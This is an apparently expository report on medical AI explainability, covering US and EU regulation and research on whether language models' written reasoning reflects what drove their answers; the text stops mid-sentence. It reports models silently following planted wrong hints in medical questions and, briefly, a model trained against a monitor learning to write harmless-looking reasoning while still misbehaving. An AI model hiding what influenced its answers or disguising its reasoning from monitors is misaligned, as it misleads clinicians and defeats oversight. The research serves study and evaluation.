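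Judges must give the parties reasons, and a higher court can overturn a decision if those reasons are legally unsound, but it does not investigate what went on in the judge's mind. A judge's reasons mainly justify the decision, whereas a US lender must state what led it to refuse credit. Arguments about medical AI often confuse these two purposes. A doctor checking whether 2.5 mg is the right dose needs a justification, but a hospital that wants to know whether the model will get the next patient right needs to know what caused the answer.

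Aviation has the strictest demands on how software is built. Regulators want failures that would bring down an airliner to be extremely improbable, which their guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying around the clock. Developers therefore also have to show that they built the software properly. Under DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, they trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The most demanding checks apply to software whose failure would be catastrophic.

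In aviation, traceability means linking a written requirement to the code that implements it, rather than linking a claim to its source. None of a language model's parameters implements a particular requirement, so it is very hard to certify a language model to fly an aircraft this way. Medicine is more permissive, because a hospital can use a system without this kind of traceability if there is good enough evidence from patients.

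### US rules on advice to clinicians

In the US, software can count as a medical device, which brings it under the FDA. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software for health professionals from that category. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated January 29, sets out how the agency interprets the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

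- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

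The requirement of independent review is the closest US medical law comes to demanding an explanation. The FDA recommends meeting it with a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the studies that validated it. The software should also flag anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. The agency adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the logic applied to the patient, such as how the patient's details match a guideline's criteria.

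For apixaban, a product could show the woman's age, weight and creatinine beside the label's three thresholds. The doctor could then confirm the dose without knowing anything about the language model's computation. One of the FDA's examples of software that can escape device regulation recommends how to use a drug in line with its approved label. "Basis" could mean the causes of an output, but the FDA's recommendations concern the clinical grounds for the advice and the development of the tool as a whole. They do not include a test of whether the grounds shown on the screen produced the answer.

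The data behind a language model would be harder to describe. The FDA wants clinicians to be able to judge whether the data represent their own patients, which they can hardly do with a language model's training text. A company that builds a medical product on another firm's model may not even know what text the model was trained on.

Software that fails the test is still legal, but it counts as a device, and the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. US law therefore lets developers choose between letting clinicians review the basis of the advice and accepting regulation as a device. This choice resembles the ethical dispute over reasons and track records.

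Developers of urgent tools do not have this choice. The FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of advice in an emergency, and are more likely to over-rely on automated suggestions when hurried. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can qualify for lighter regulation, but it is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A tool like the one in the Australian intensive care study, which warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead, would probably be a device too.

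The 2026 guidance also relaxes the FDA's approach to software that gives a single answer, as language models often do. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, a comparison with the 2022 version by the consultancy Hardian Health, lists this among the main changes.

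Software that gives recommendations to patients gets no such exclusion, although the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules for low-risk products. In both cases, whether the rules apply depends on the software's intended use. A general chatbot that its developer does not offer for medical use may fall outside them, even if thousands of doctors ask it about doses.

### Facts about the tool in US health records

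A separate US rule was meant to inform hospitals about the predictive tools in their health records software, which the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies. From January 2025, certified products that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes these as covering who built and paid for the tool, its purpose and known risks, its training data, its performance, and the plans for monitoring it. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

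According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the definition of a predictive tool included technology, whatever its level of risk, that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A language model that recommends treatments would seem to fit. But the 31 attributes described the tool as a whole, so a developer could supply them all without giving a reason for any single output.

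ONC is abolishing these disclosure requirements through its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, which is part of a wider effort to reduce the burden on developers. GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives December 28, 2026 as the main effective date, so the requirements remain in force until then. The final rule removes 14 certification criteria, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The original proposal would have removed 34 of the 60, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

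ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who buy tools and oversee their safety, rather than clinicians at the bedside.

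The commenters have the better argument. A nurse doesn't need a description of the training data, just as a bank clerk doesn't need a validation report, but the committee deciding whether to buy the tool does need that description. ONC expects the FDA to take care of safety, but many tools in health records fall outside device review. Nonalgorithmic notes that only the nondiscrimination rule remains at the federal level for those tools. Hospitals can write the 31 attributes into their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but a small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get them.

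### EU rules on medical devices and AI

In the EU, most AI medical devices will have to satisfy two sets of rules. One of these, the Medical Devices Regulation, already requires manufacturers to show with clinical evidence that a device is safe and performs as intended, and to monitor it after sale. Software must also be designed to give repeatable and reliable results, which could be a problem for a language model that answers the same question differently each time. The regulation does not require a reason for each output. As in the US, whether it applies depends on the software's intended purpose, so general-purpose software does not become a device just because a hospital uses it.

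The AI Act adds further duties for "high-risk" systems. A medical device counts as high-risk if it contains AI and an outside body has to assess it before sale. According to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), this group includes all devices in classes IIa, IIb and III, but not the simplest class I devices or those a hospital makes for its own use. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or above.

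The duties cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. For traceability, the system must automatically log events while it runs, so that investigators can trace what happened. For explanation, its makers must give the hospital or clinic enough information to interpret the outputs and use them properly. Barbosa and colleagues point out that the Act does not prescribe any particular method of explanation. A manufacturer might use an explanation method to help meet the duty, but could also rely on clear instructions, known limits and performance figures.

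These duties do not yet apply. They were due to reach AI in medical devices in August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July, postponed that to August 2, 2028. Products already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Whether existing products that use language models are covered will depend largely on whether switching to a new model version counts as a significant change.

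The same amendment set lighter requirements for some other industries. It moved machinery to a list of products that the AI Act regulates mainly through their own sector's laws. Future aviation rules on AI safety components likewise only have to take the Act's requirements "into account". MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a statement from the medical technology industry, objects that industrial AI received an exemption but medical devices did not. The Commission can still lift individual AI Act duties where device law gives equivalent protection. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that a December 2025 proposal would go further and make device law the main framework.

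The amendment also allows more organisations, including hospitals that use high-risk systems, to process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

The AI Act gives patients themselves only a narrow right to an explanation. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, a person significantly affected by certain decisions can obtain an explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". This right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes credit scoring, eligibility for public healthcare and emergency triage. An AI device that helps diagnose heart failure is normally high-risk under a different part of the Act, so a patient it misdiagnoses would not have this right, although someone refused a loan would. The high-risk rules do not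 apply to Annex III systems until December 2, 2027.

Data protection law may help some patients. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as requiring an AI system to justify its specific conclusions, but the regulation is narrower than that. The right that the phone customer relied on applies to significant decisions made solely by automated means, so it usually doesn't cover a doctor who considers a model's advice and then decides. However, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to a hospital whose staff always adopt a model's ranking.

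### What is particular to medicine

Medicine differs from other fields because it combines difficulties that each occur elsewhere. Lenders never see what would have happened to the people they refused, airlines cannot undo a crash, and lawyers answer personally for documents that a model helped to write. A wrong diagnosis can involve all three problems, and the doctor often has no quick way to check it. Medicine's demand for reasons is not uniquely strict, since US lenders have a clearer duty to give the real factors behind a decision. Aviation is stricter about how developers build software, while medicine relies more heavily on studies of what happens to patients because so much else is uncertain.

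Some medical decisions also resemble credit decisions more than diagnoses. Nonalgorithmic describes a US pilot in which AI helps to decide whether Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, should approve a treatment in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest approved more than half of them, bringing the total to 84%. Part of the vendors' pay comes from the savings on denials. A human reviewer can check such a request against the coverage rules within days, and to appeal a denial, a patient needs to know which rule or fact counted against the request.

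A duty modelled on US credit law would make sense for decisions like these. A hospital or insurer that used a language model would have to name the factors that actually led to a refusal, and could not repeat the model's written reasons without evidence that they were the real ones.

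## Whether a model's stated reasoning is its real reasoning

A rule that insurers must give the real reasons for a refusal only works if someone can find out what those reasons were. Language models will write out reasons for almost any answer. Researchers have tested whether it is safe to take these at face value, mostly by changing something in the question and checking how the answer and explanation change. The strongest evidence is that models often fail to mention something that changed their answer. It is harder to show that the reasons they do give are false, and some of the most striking figures don't show this.

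### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four conditions that separate a faithful explanation from one that is merely plausible:

- **Causal relevance:** each stated step matters to the answer. A step fails if someone could replace it with its opposite and get the same answer.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer depends on the stated steps, and not on something else that the steps merely justify.
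- **Completeness:** the steps include every factor that was critical to the answer, though not every detail of the computation.
- **Soundness:** the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as the rules of logic.

A model's answer can depend on information that its stated reasoning doesn't mention. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm works out that the long side is 13 cm and adds the three to get 30 cm. If the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from. Models can also write down a mistake and then correct it without saying so. A model might calculate the long side as 16 cm, for example, but use the correct 13 cm in the next step. The final answer is then right, but it doesn't follow from the written steps.

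Unlike the other conditions, soundness concerns the quality of the reasoning rather than whether the model actually used it. If a model chose an apixaban dose by kidney function alone, "because of her kidneys" would be a faithful account of unsound reasoning. Barez and colleagues accept that a model can reason badly and that soundness is therefore not a strict requirement, but they later call all four conditions jointly necessary. A hospital that wants to know what led a model to choose a dose should test for relevance, dependence and completeness, and judge soundness separately.

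Barez and colleagues also measured how often researchers treat stated reasoning as real interpretability. They used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought, dating from April 2024 to June 2025, by the claims they made. In 21.7% of the papers, a central method or safety argument would fail if the stated reasoning were unfaithful. This was true of 14 of 35 papers in medicine (40%), 14 of 37 on autonomous systems (38%) and 3 of 13 in law and finance (23%). These samples are too small to rank the fields, with 95% confidence intervals of about 26% to 56% for medicine and about 8% to 50% for law and finance.

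### Planting a hint

The usual test of completeness has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted option, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early test in 2023. They rearranged the options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Chen and colleagues put the answer in the prompt as a hint and tested models that write long reasoning before they reply. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25%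 of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to medicine in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, using 100 MedQA questions and three commercial models from 2025. The pattern of correct options no longer had much effect. After three worked examples in which the answer was always B, the models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. But when the prompt ended with an incorrect hint, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", the models usually followed it.

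| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

A model can reasonably follow a hint that the user presents as fact, but a reader of its explanation would usually see only medical reasons for an answer the model would otherwise have rejected. Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time, whether or not it acknowledged the hint. When the hint was correct, Claude answered every question correctly and never acknowledged the hint, so a reader would have seen only medical reasoning for those answers.

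Afolabi and colleagues found the acknowledgements by searching for phrases such as "based on the hint", which could miss subtler ones. They also asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning. A model may write a much longer reasoning trace before its visible reply, and examining that trace can give different results.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. In one version the sentence was a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and in another it asserted that the wrong option was correct. The assertion misled all three models they tested more often than the made-up claim did. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after an assertion and 21% of the time after a made-up claim.

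On a subset of 1,153 questions, 81% to 98% of reasoning traces mentioned the misleading sentence, depending on the model and the type of sentence, but only 7% to 90% of visible replies did. Replies were least likely to mention the bare assertion, which was the more effective type, and omitted it in 73% to 93% of cases. Companies withhold the full traces of their leading models, so a doctor who uses one usually sees only the reply.

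Misleading statements like those in these experiments also get into real medical records. A doctor may enter a wrong diagnosis that others then copy from note to note until it looks like established history. The apparent source of a statement also matters. GPT-5.4 chose the planted option 71 percentage points more often when Linzmayer and Elhadad attributed the bare assertion to an authority, compared with 4 points when they attributed it to the patient. A model could therefore be especially likely to rely on a mistaken diagnosis in a specialist's letter, and its reply might not mention that it had done so.

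### Whether an omission makes the reasoning unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) responds to an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues and argues that hint tests overstate the problem. A model computes across many components at once, so any written explanation has to leave most of the computation out. An explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete without being wrong about the rest. Zaman and Srivastava think hint tests measure whether a model reports a known influence, which is useful to know but is not the same as faithfulness.

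Researchers had models answer each hinted question 128 times to test whether the models' failure to mention the hint was partly due to chance. They then estimated the probability that at least one of several explanations would mention it. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this probability reached nearly 90% with 16 explanations from one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% for two others. When the hint was hidden in metadata or consisted of black squares marking an option, generating more explanations made little difference for these models.

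They also tested whether reasoning that doesn't mention the hint can still carry its influence. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the hinted option. The hint's effect can then reach the answer in two ways:

direct effect = *p*(hinted question, original reasoning) − *p*(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = *p*(original question, hinted reasoning) − *p*(original question, original reasoning)

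To measure the indirect effect, the researchers take reasoning the model wrote with the hint and attach it to a question without one. If the hinted option becomes more likely, the reasoning itself must have caused the change. With the professor's hint, this happened for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The written reasoning was therefore not just a justification for an answer the model had already chosen.

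These were all general-knowledge questions, but Linzmayer and Elhadad found something similar in medicine. They took 40 traces in which a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, reached the planted answer without mentioning the planted sentence. They cut each trace off at various points, attached the first part to the question without the planted sentence, and had the model answer 30 times. When the planted sentence was a made-up clinical claim, the planted answer typically reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the trace. When it was a bare assertion, this took nearly three-quarters of the trace, though some of that late rise may just be the model settling on an answer, as it would in any trace.

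Barez and colleagues reply that hint tests may exaggerate how common unfaithfulness is, but that any notable amount of it is dangerous. A stronger reply for medicine is that a doctor reads one explanation, not sixteen, and an omission is serious if it leaves out what changed the answer. Suppose a misleading note leads a model to focus on the symptoms that fit heart failure and neglect those that fit pneumonia. The written steps may well have contributed to the answer, as Zaman and Srivastava argue, but the doctor wouldn't know that the model focused on those symptoms because of the note. Hint tests therefore show that a reader can't count on written reasoning to reveal the decisive influence on an answer, though they don't show that the reasoning plays no part.

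### Removing the evidence that a model cites

Ablation can test whether the reasons a model does give are relevant. Afolabi and colleagues asked the same three models for up to five reasoning steps per question, each with an exact quotation from the question to support it. They replaced one quotation at a time with the word "REDACTED", asked the question again, and counted a step as causal if the answer changed. Only 10% to 12% of steps counted as causal, depending on the model.

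Because this test removes text from the question rather than from the model's reasoning, it shows whether the model needed a particular phrase to reach its answer, but not whether it needed the step it wrote about that phrase. Sometimes the fact still appears elsewhere in the question. In one example, a baby has repeated infections, pale skin and silver hair, which point to a rare immune disorder. The researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentioned the baby's several hospital admissions for bacterial infections.

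In Afolabi and colleagues' own figures, all three models lost more correct answers than they gained when steps were removed. They nevertheless conclude that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, which would suggest that many of the steps were useless or worse. For ChatGPT-5, redaction spoiled 5% of the 92 answers that had been right and corrected 31% of the 8 that had been wrong, a loss of about 4.6 correct answers per hundred questions and a gain of about 2.5.

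Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model answered and named five clinical concepts behind its choice. The researchers removed the mentions of one concept at a time from the question and asked it again. On average, the answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts removed.

Bolla and colleagues found, surprisingly, that about 21% of the concepts cited for correct answers were necessary, compared with 40% for wrong answers. They suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then add plausible clinical language. That may be true of some answers, but a model that used every reason it cited could produce the same result.

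### Why evidence that a model used can look unnecessary

Suppose the 82-year-old woman on apixaban has a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL instead of 1.2. She now meets all three of the label's criteria for the lower dose, though only two are required. A model that follows the label counts all three and recommends 2.5 mg. Its explanation is completely faithful if it gives her age, weight and creatinine as its reasons.

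A tester changes one value at a time so that it no longer meets its criterion. If the woman is 70 instead of 82, she still meets two criteria, and the dose stays at 2.5 mg. The dose also stays the same if she weighs 80 kg or her creatinine is 1.0. The explanation scores 0 out of 3, even though the model used all three facts.

Changing two values at once shows that the dose depends on them. The table compares a model that follows the label with one that uses only creatinine and reduces the dose when it is 1.5 or more.

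| Values changed to miss the criterion | Dose from a model that follows the label | Dose from a model that uses only creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg |
| Age | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg |
| Weight | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg |
| Creatinine | 2.5 mg | 5 mg |
| Age and weight | 5 mg | 2.5 mg |
| Age and creatinine | 5 mg | 5 mg |
| Weight and creatinine | 5 mg | 5 mg |

If both models cite all three facts, the one that uses only creatinine scores 1 out of 3, because only changing creatinine changes its dose. Two of its three stated reasons are false, yet a test of single changes would rate it as more faithful than the model that follows the label. Changing age and weight together distinguishes the two, because only the model that follows the label then gives a different dose.

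With the original creatinine of 1.2, a model that followed the label and cited her age and weight would have scored 2 out of 2, because she needed both to qualify for the lower dose. The model uses the same method in both cases, and its score falls only because the second patient has more evidence for the lower dose.

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, make the general point about the study by Afolabi and colleagues that removing one step at a time doesn't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information in the remaining steps. Afolabi and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. Similar redundancy can exist inside a model, which may have several routes to the same answer.

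Redundancy could also explain why correct answers score lower. If many findings in a case point to the right diagnosis, a model will probably reach it, even with one finding removed. If few do, the model is more likely to be wrong, and removing one finding is more likely to change its answer.

Unstable answers are another possible explanation. If a model chooses one option in 70% of runs and another in 30%, two runs of the same question will disagree 42% of the time (1 − 0.7² − 0.3²). For a model that splits 95% to 5%, the figure is 9.5%. If the runs in the removal test varied by chance in this way, many concepts behind unstable answers would have looked necessary when they weren't. Bolla and colleagues found that concepts seemed less necessary when a model answered more consistently (correlation −0.466). They treat this as a warning that consistent answers may rest on shortcuts, but redundancy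 and chance would produce the same pattern.

Removing more than one concept at a time would help to separate these explanations. If removing all five cited concepts doesn't change an answer, redundancy among them can't be the reason. The model may have recognised a published exam question, or relied on something it didn't cite. Testers would also need to remove the same number of uncited facts for comparison, since almost any answer will change once enough of the case is gone. The main obstacle is the number of runs. Testing all 31 combinations of five concepts ten times each, for six models and 150 questions, would take 279,000 runs, compared with 4,500 for testing each concept once on its own.

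### Comparing what matters with what the model mentions

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, use a finer measure than whether one answer changed. Their method relies on counterfactual edits, which rewrite a question so that one fact is different or missing and everything else stays the same. It has four steps:

1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the patient's vital signs.
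2. GPT-4o rewrites the question once for each concept, changing or removing only that concept.
3. The model under test answers every version 50 times, which gives a probability for each option.
4. The researchers compare how much each concept affected the answers with how often the explanations presented it as an influence.

They measure a concept's effect by how far the probabilities move. If P(y) is the probability of option y for the original question and P′(y) its probability after the edit, the effect is

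Σ P′(y) × log(P′(y) ÷ P(y))

summed over the options, and averaged if there are several edits. It is zero if the edit changes nothing. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cite them. A score of 1 means that the two match perfectly, 0 means that they are unrelated, and a negative score means that the explanations tend to cite the less influential concepts.

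On 30 MedQA questions about patients, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 for faithfulness, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The uncertainty ranges are very wide (0.01 to 0.59 for Claude, for example), so the study can't show which model is the most faithful. All three models are also several generations old. The method is good at showing where an explanation goes wrong.

One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice. She has low blood pressure and a slow pulse, insists that she is fat, and refuses food and further fluids. On arrival at hospital she is "alert and oriented". Her mental state had the largest effect of any concept on Claude's answers about long-term treatment (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It mentioned her vital signs every time, although their effect was only 0.07, and her refusal of treatment 96% of the time (0.10). A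 doctor who read the explanations would have had a poor idea of which facts most influenced Claude's answers.

This method is less affected by chance than a single comparison, because it uses many answers to each version. It is still vulnerable to redundancy, because it edits one concept at a time. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest editing several together.

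### Editing the reasoning itself

These ablation tests left the model's written steps unchanged, but Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited them directly in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, a study of 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They cut the reasoning short, deleted a step, replaced a key word or reordered the steps, then had the model continue from the damaged version. The median loss in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original score.

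These results suggest that the models don't use their reasoning, although they still had the full question and could have solved it again. Nine of the models also answered without writing any reasoning, and the median difference in accuracy was 0.4 points in favour of answering directly. Most of the nine gained little or nothing from writing out their steps on these questions, which makes it more likely that the reasoning wasn't needed.

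Xu and colleagues also edited the questions, for example by changing "reports fever" to "does not report fever". In 72.9% of cases, the new reasoning did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same. The unchanged answers were usually acceptable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and agreed that the original answer was still defensible, or at worst ambiguous, in 98.5% of them. The failure to mention the edits is more worrying. For example, when the researchers changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form, Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form.

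A model may also consider a change but not mention it because it makes no difference, so the 72.9% may include some reasonable omissions. The figure comes from 11 open models, mostly small and well behind current ones, with average accuracy between 24% and 68%. For the three commercial models, the researchers saved the answers to the edited questions but not the reasoning.

Xu and colleagues call reasoning decorative if it doesn't drive the model's answer, and unfaithful only if it also misdescribes what did. Their tests address only whether reasoning is decorative, and they add that decorative reasoning may still help a reader check the answer.

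### What stated reasoning is still good for

A doctor can often check a stated reason even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer. If a model names a diagnosis and lists the findings that support it, the doctor can confirm that the patient has those findings and that they fit the disease. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that takes a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training text but explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation is unfaithful, but it still helps the doctor understand and verify the diagnosis.

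The explanation serves here only as a justification for this one answer, and something it doesn't mention may also have influenced the model. A doctor who finds every stated reason correct has good grounds for accepting the answer if those reasons are enough to support it. In an uncertain diagnosis they often aren't, because a different selection of findings might support a different disease. Convincing explanations can also lead people to trust answers too much.

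Written reasoning is more likely to be part of a model's real computation when the task is too hard to do without it. For example, a model that estimates kidney function with the Cockcroft–Gault formula may need to write down intermediate numbers and use them in later steps. Most of the medical experiments used multiple-choice questions, and on the questions Xu and colleagues chose, models did about as well without writing any reasoning. The experiments' results may not apply to long, complicated cases, but that doesn't justify assuming that reasoning about such cases is faithful without testing it.

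Full reasoning traces can also help catch errors, even when they are an incomplete account of the model's reasoning. Linzmayer and Elhadad had another language model look for answers that the misleading sentences had corrupted. It caught 78% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of sound answers when it could read an open model's trace and had guidance on what to look for. It caught at most 32% when it could read only the visible replies. A hospital that wants this kind of monitoring so has reason to prefer a model whose full trace it can read.

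This advantage could disappear if developers train models to produce reasoning that looks good. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training rewarded a model for reasoning that passed a monitor's check. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

Some researchers reject the argument that people give unfaithful reasons too. Training can teach a model, even by accident, to separate what it says from what it thinks, but it does not normally do this to people. People who make important decisions are also held to account through other evidence, such as official documents. Researchers can also examine the inside of a model in ways that would be unacceptable with a person, so it is reasonable to expect more of models.

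Stated reasons also help testers decide what to test. If a model's stated reason for reducing a dose is the patient's kidneys, a tester knows to change the creatinine value, alone and together with age or weight.

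## Reading a model's internal workings

Testers can remove or reword a fact only if it is in the question. In the apixaban example, the model's dose might have depended on a loose association between frail old women and small doses, but the question contained no word such as "frail" to delete. Researchers who have a model's files can look for such causes in the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. They can often show that these numbers contain a piece of information, but to show that the model uses it, they have to change the numbers and see whether the answer changes.

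### Activations and probes

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes them to the next layer. The model's parameters stay the same for every patient, while the activations depend on what the doctor typed.

A probe is a small, separate formula that estimates a fact from the activations. To build one for age, researchers run the model on descriptions of many patients and record the activations at one layer (a₁, a₂ and so on). They then choose the weights that bring

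w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + … + b

as close as possible to each patient's age, and try the formula on new patients. If it works, the activations at that layer contain the age in a form that a simple formula can read.

Even when a probe can recover a piece of information, the model may not use it. The apixaban question states the woman's creatinine, so a probe could probably recover that value even if the model chose the dose from her age and weight alone. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the model may hold it in a form that this kind of probe can't read.

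### Maps of medical knowledge in open models

In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) searched five open models, whose parameters anyone can download, for information about ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs. They used four methods, some of which show only that this information is present.

For age, they gave the models sentences such as "He is 20 years old", compressed the activations to two dimensions and fitted a straight-line formula, much like a probe, to predict age. At each model's best layer, the formula was very accurate (an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is perfect), which is unsurprising because the sentences stated the ages. One layer of Llama 3.3 70B also had a gap between ages 17 and 18, as if the model grouped children and adults separately. The gap alone doesn't show that the model answers questions about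 a 17-year-old differently from questions about an 18-year-old.

Llama's internal representations of drugs grouped somewhat better by medical specialty than by how the drugs work. Grouping by specialty would put a statin near a beta blocker, because both are heart drugs. But both groupings were weak. On a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means clearly separate ones, Llama's best scores were 0.19 for specialty and 0.07 for how the drugs work, with wide uncertainty around both.

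Activation patching comes closer to showing what a model uses. Marinescu and colleagues asked for the most likely cause of memory problems in a 75-year-old, where they expected "dementia", and in a 5-year-old, where they expected "epilepsy". They then ran the second question again with one layer's outputs copied from the first. If D is the model's score for "dementia" minus its score for "epilepsy", the effect of the patch is

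(D patched − D child) ÷ (D older patient − D child)

In an invented example, the score is 4 for the older patient, −2 for the child and 1 for the child after patching. The patch raises the child's score by 3, which is half the 6-point gap between the two patients, so the effect is 0.5 and the model moves halfway to the older patient's answer. Because the two questions differ only in age, the copied numbers must carry something that depends on age and affects the answer. In a late layer, this may be the diagnosis rather than the age itself.

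This measure worked badly for drug doses. It normally lies between 0 and 1, but at the best layer it averaged more than 1 in four of the five models, and 7.33 in Qwen, with a spread of 12.29. The formula becomes unstable when the two original questions produce similar scores, because the divisor is then close to zero. Marinescu and colleagues call their dosage results inconclusive.

They also tried removing whole layers. To test age, they asked "How long do people live around the world?", which is about a general fact rather than a patient. Removing a layer also removes everything else it does, so a worse answer doesn't show that the layer specialises in age.

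The combined map places most of Llama's medical knowledge in the first half of its 80 layers, with knowledge about age in the first few and knowledge about drugs roughly between layers 15 and 45. In Qwen and GPT-OSS, most of the evidence pointed to the second half. Researchers therefore can't assume that findings from one model hold for another.

### Splitting activations into features

Individual neurons, the small computing units within a layer, often respond to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these concepts. It converts a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activations from those features as x̂. Training minimises

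‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (a penalty for active features)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations, the second keeps the number of active features small, and λ sets the balance between them.

Many of the resulting features have a recognizable meaning, such as a disease or a symptom. Researchers infer the meaning by reading passages of text that activate the feature, and they can get it wrong. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that the researchers first thought stood for sums ending in 5, but that actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could discover this because it was possible to test every addition of two numbers below 100. A feature for kidney failure can't be tested as completely, because nobody can list every way of describing a patient with failing kidneys.

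Features can also be narrower than the concept a researcher wants to find. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Likewise, suppressing one kidney feature might leave several others in place.

Some researchers now doubt that a second network is necessary. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence for tangled neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports this hypothesis with experiments on an open Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the model's neuron activations raised its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. Given short written descriptions of neurons, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron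 would respond to a passage, although the comparison passages were random text. If this approach holds up, researchers could study a medical model's own neurons and avoid the errors that a second network introduces.

### Tracing a diagnosis

An attribution graph goes a step further than a list of features by estimating how they affect one another and the output. Ameisen and colleagues build one as follows:

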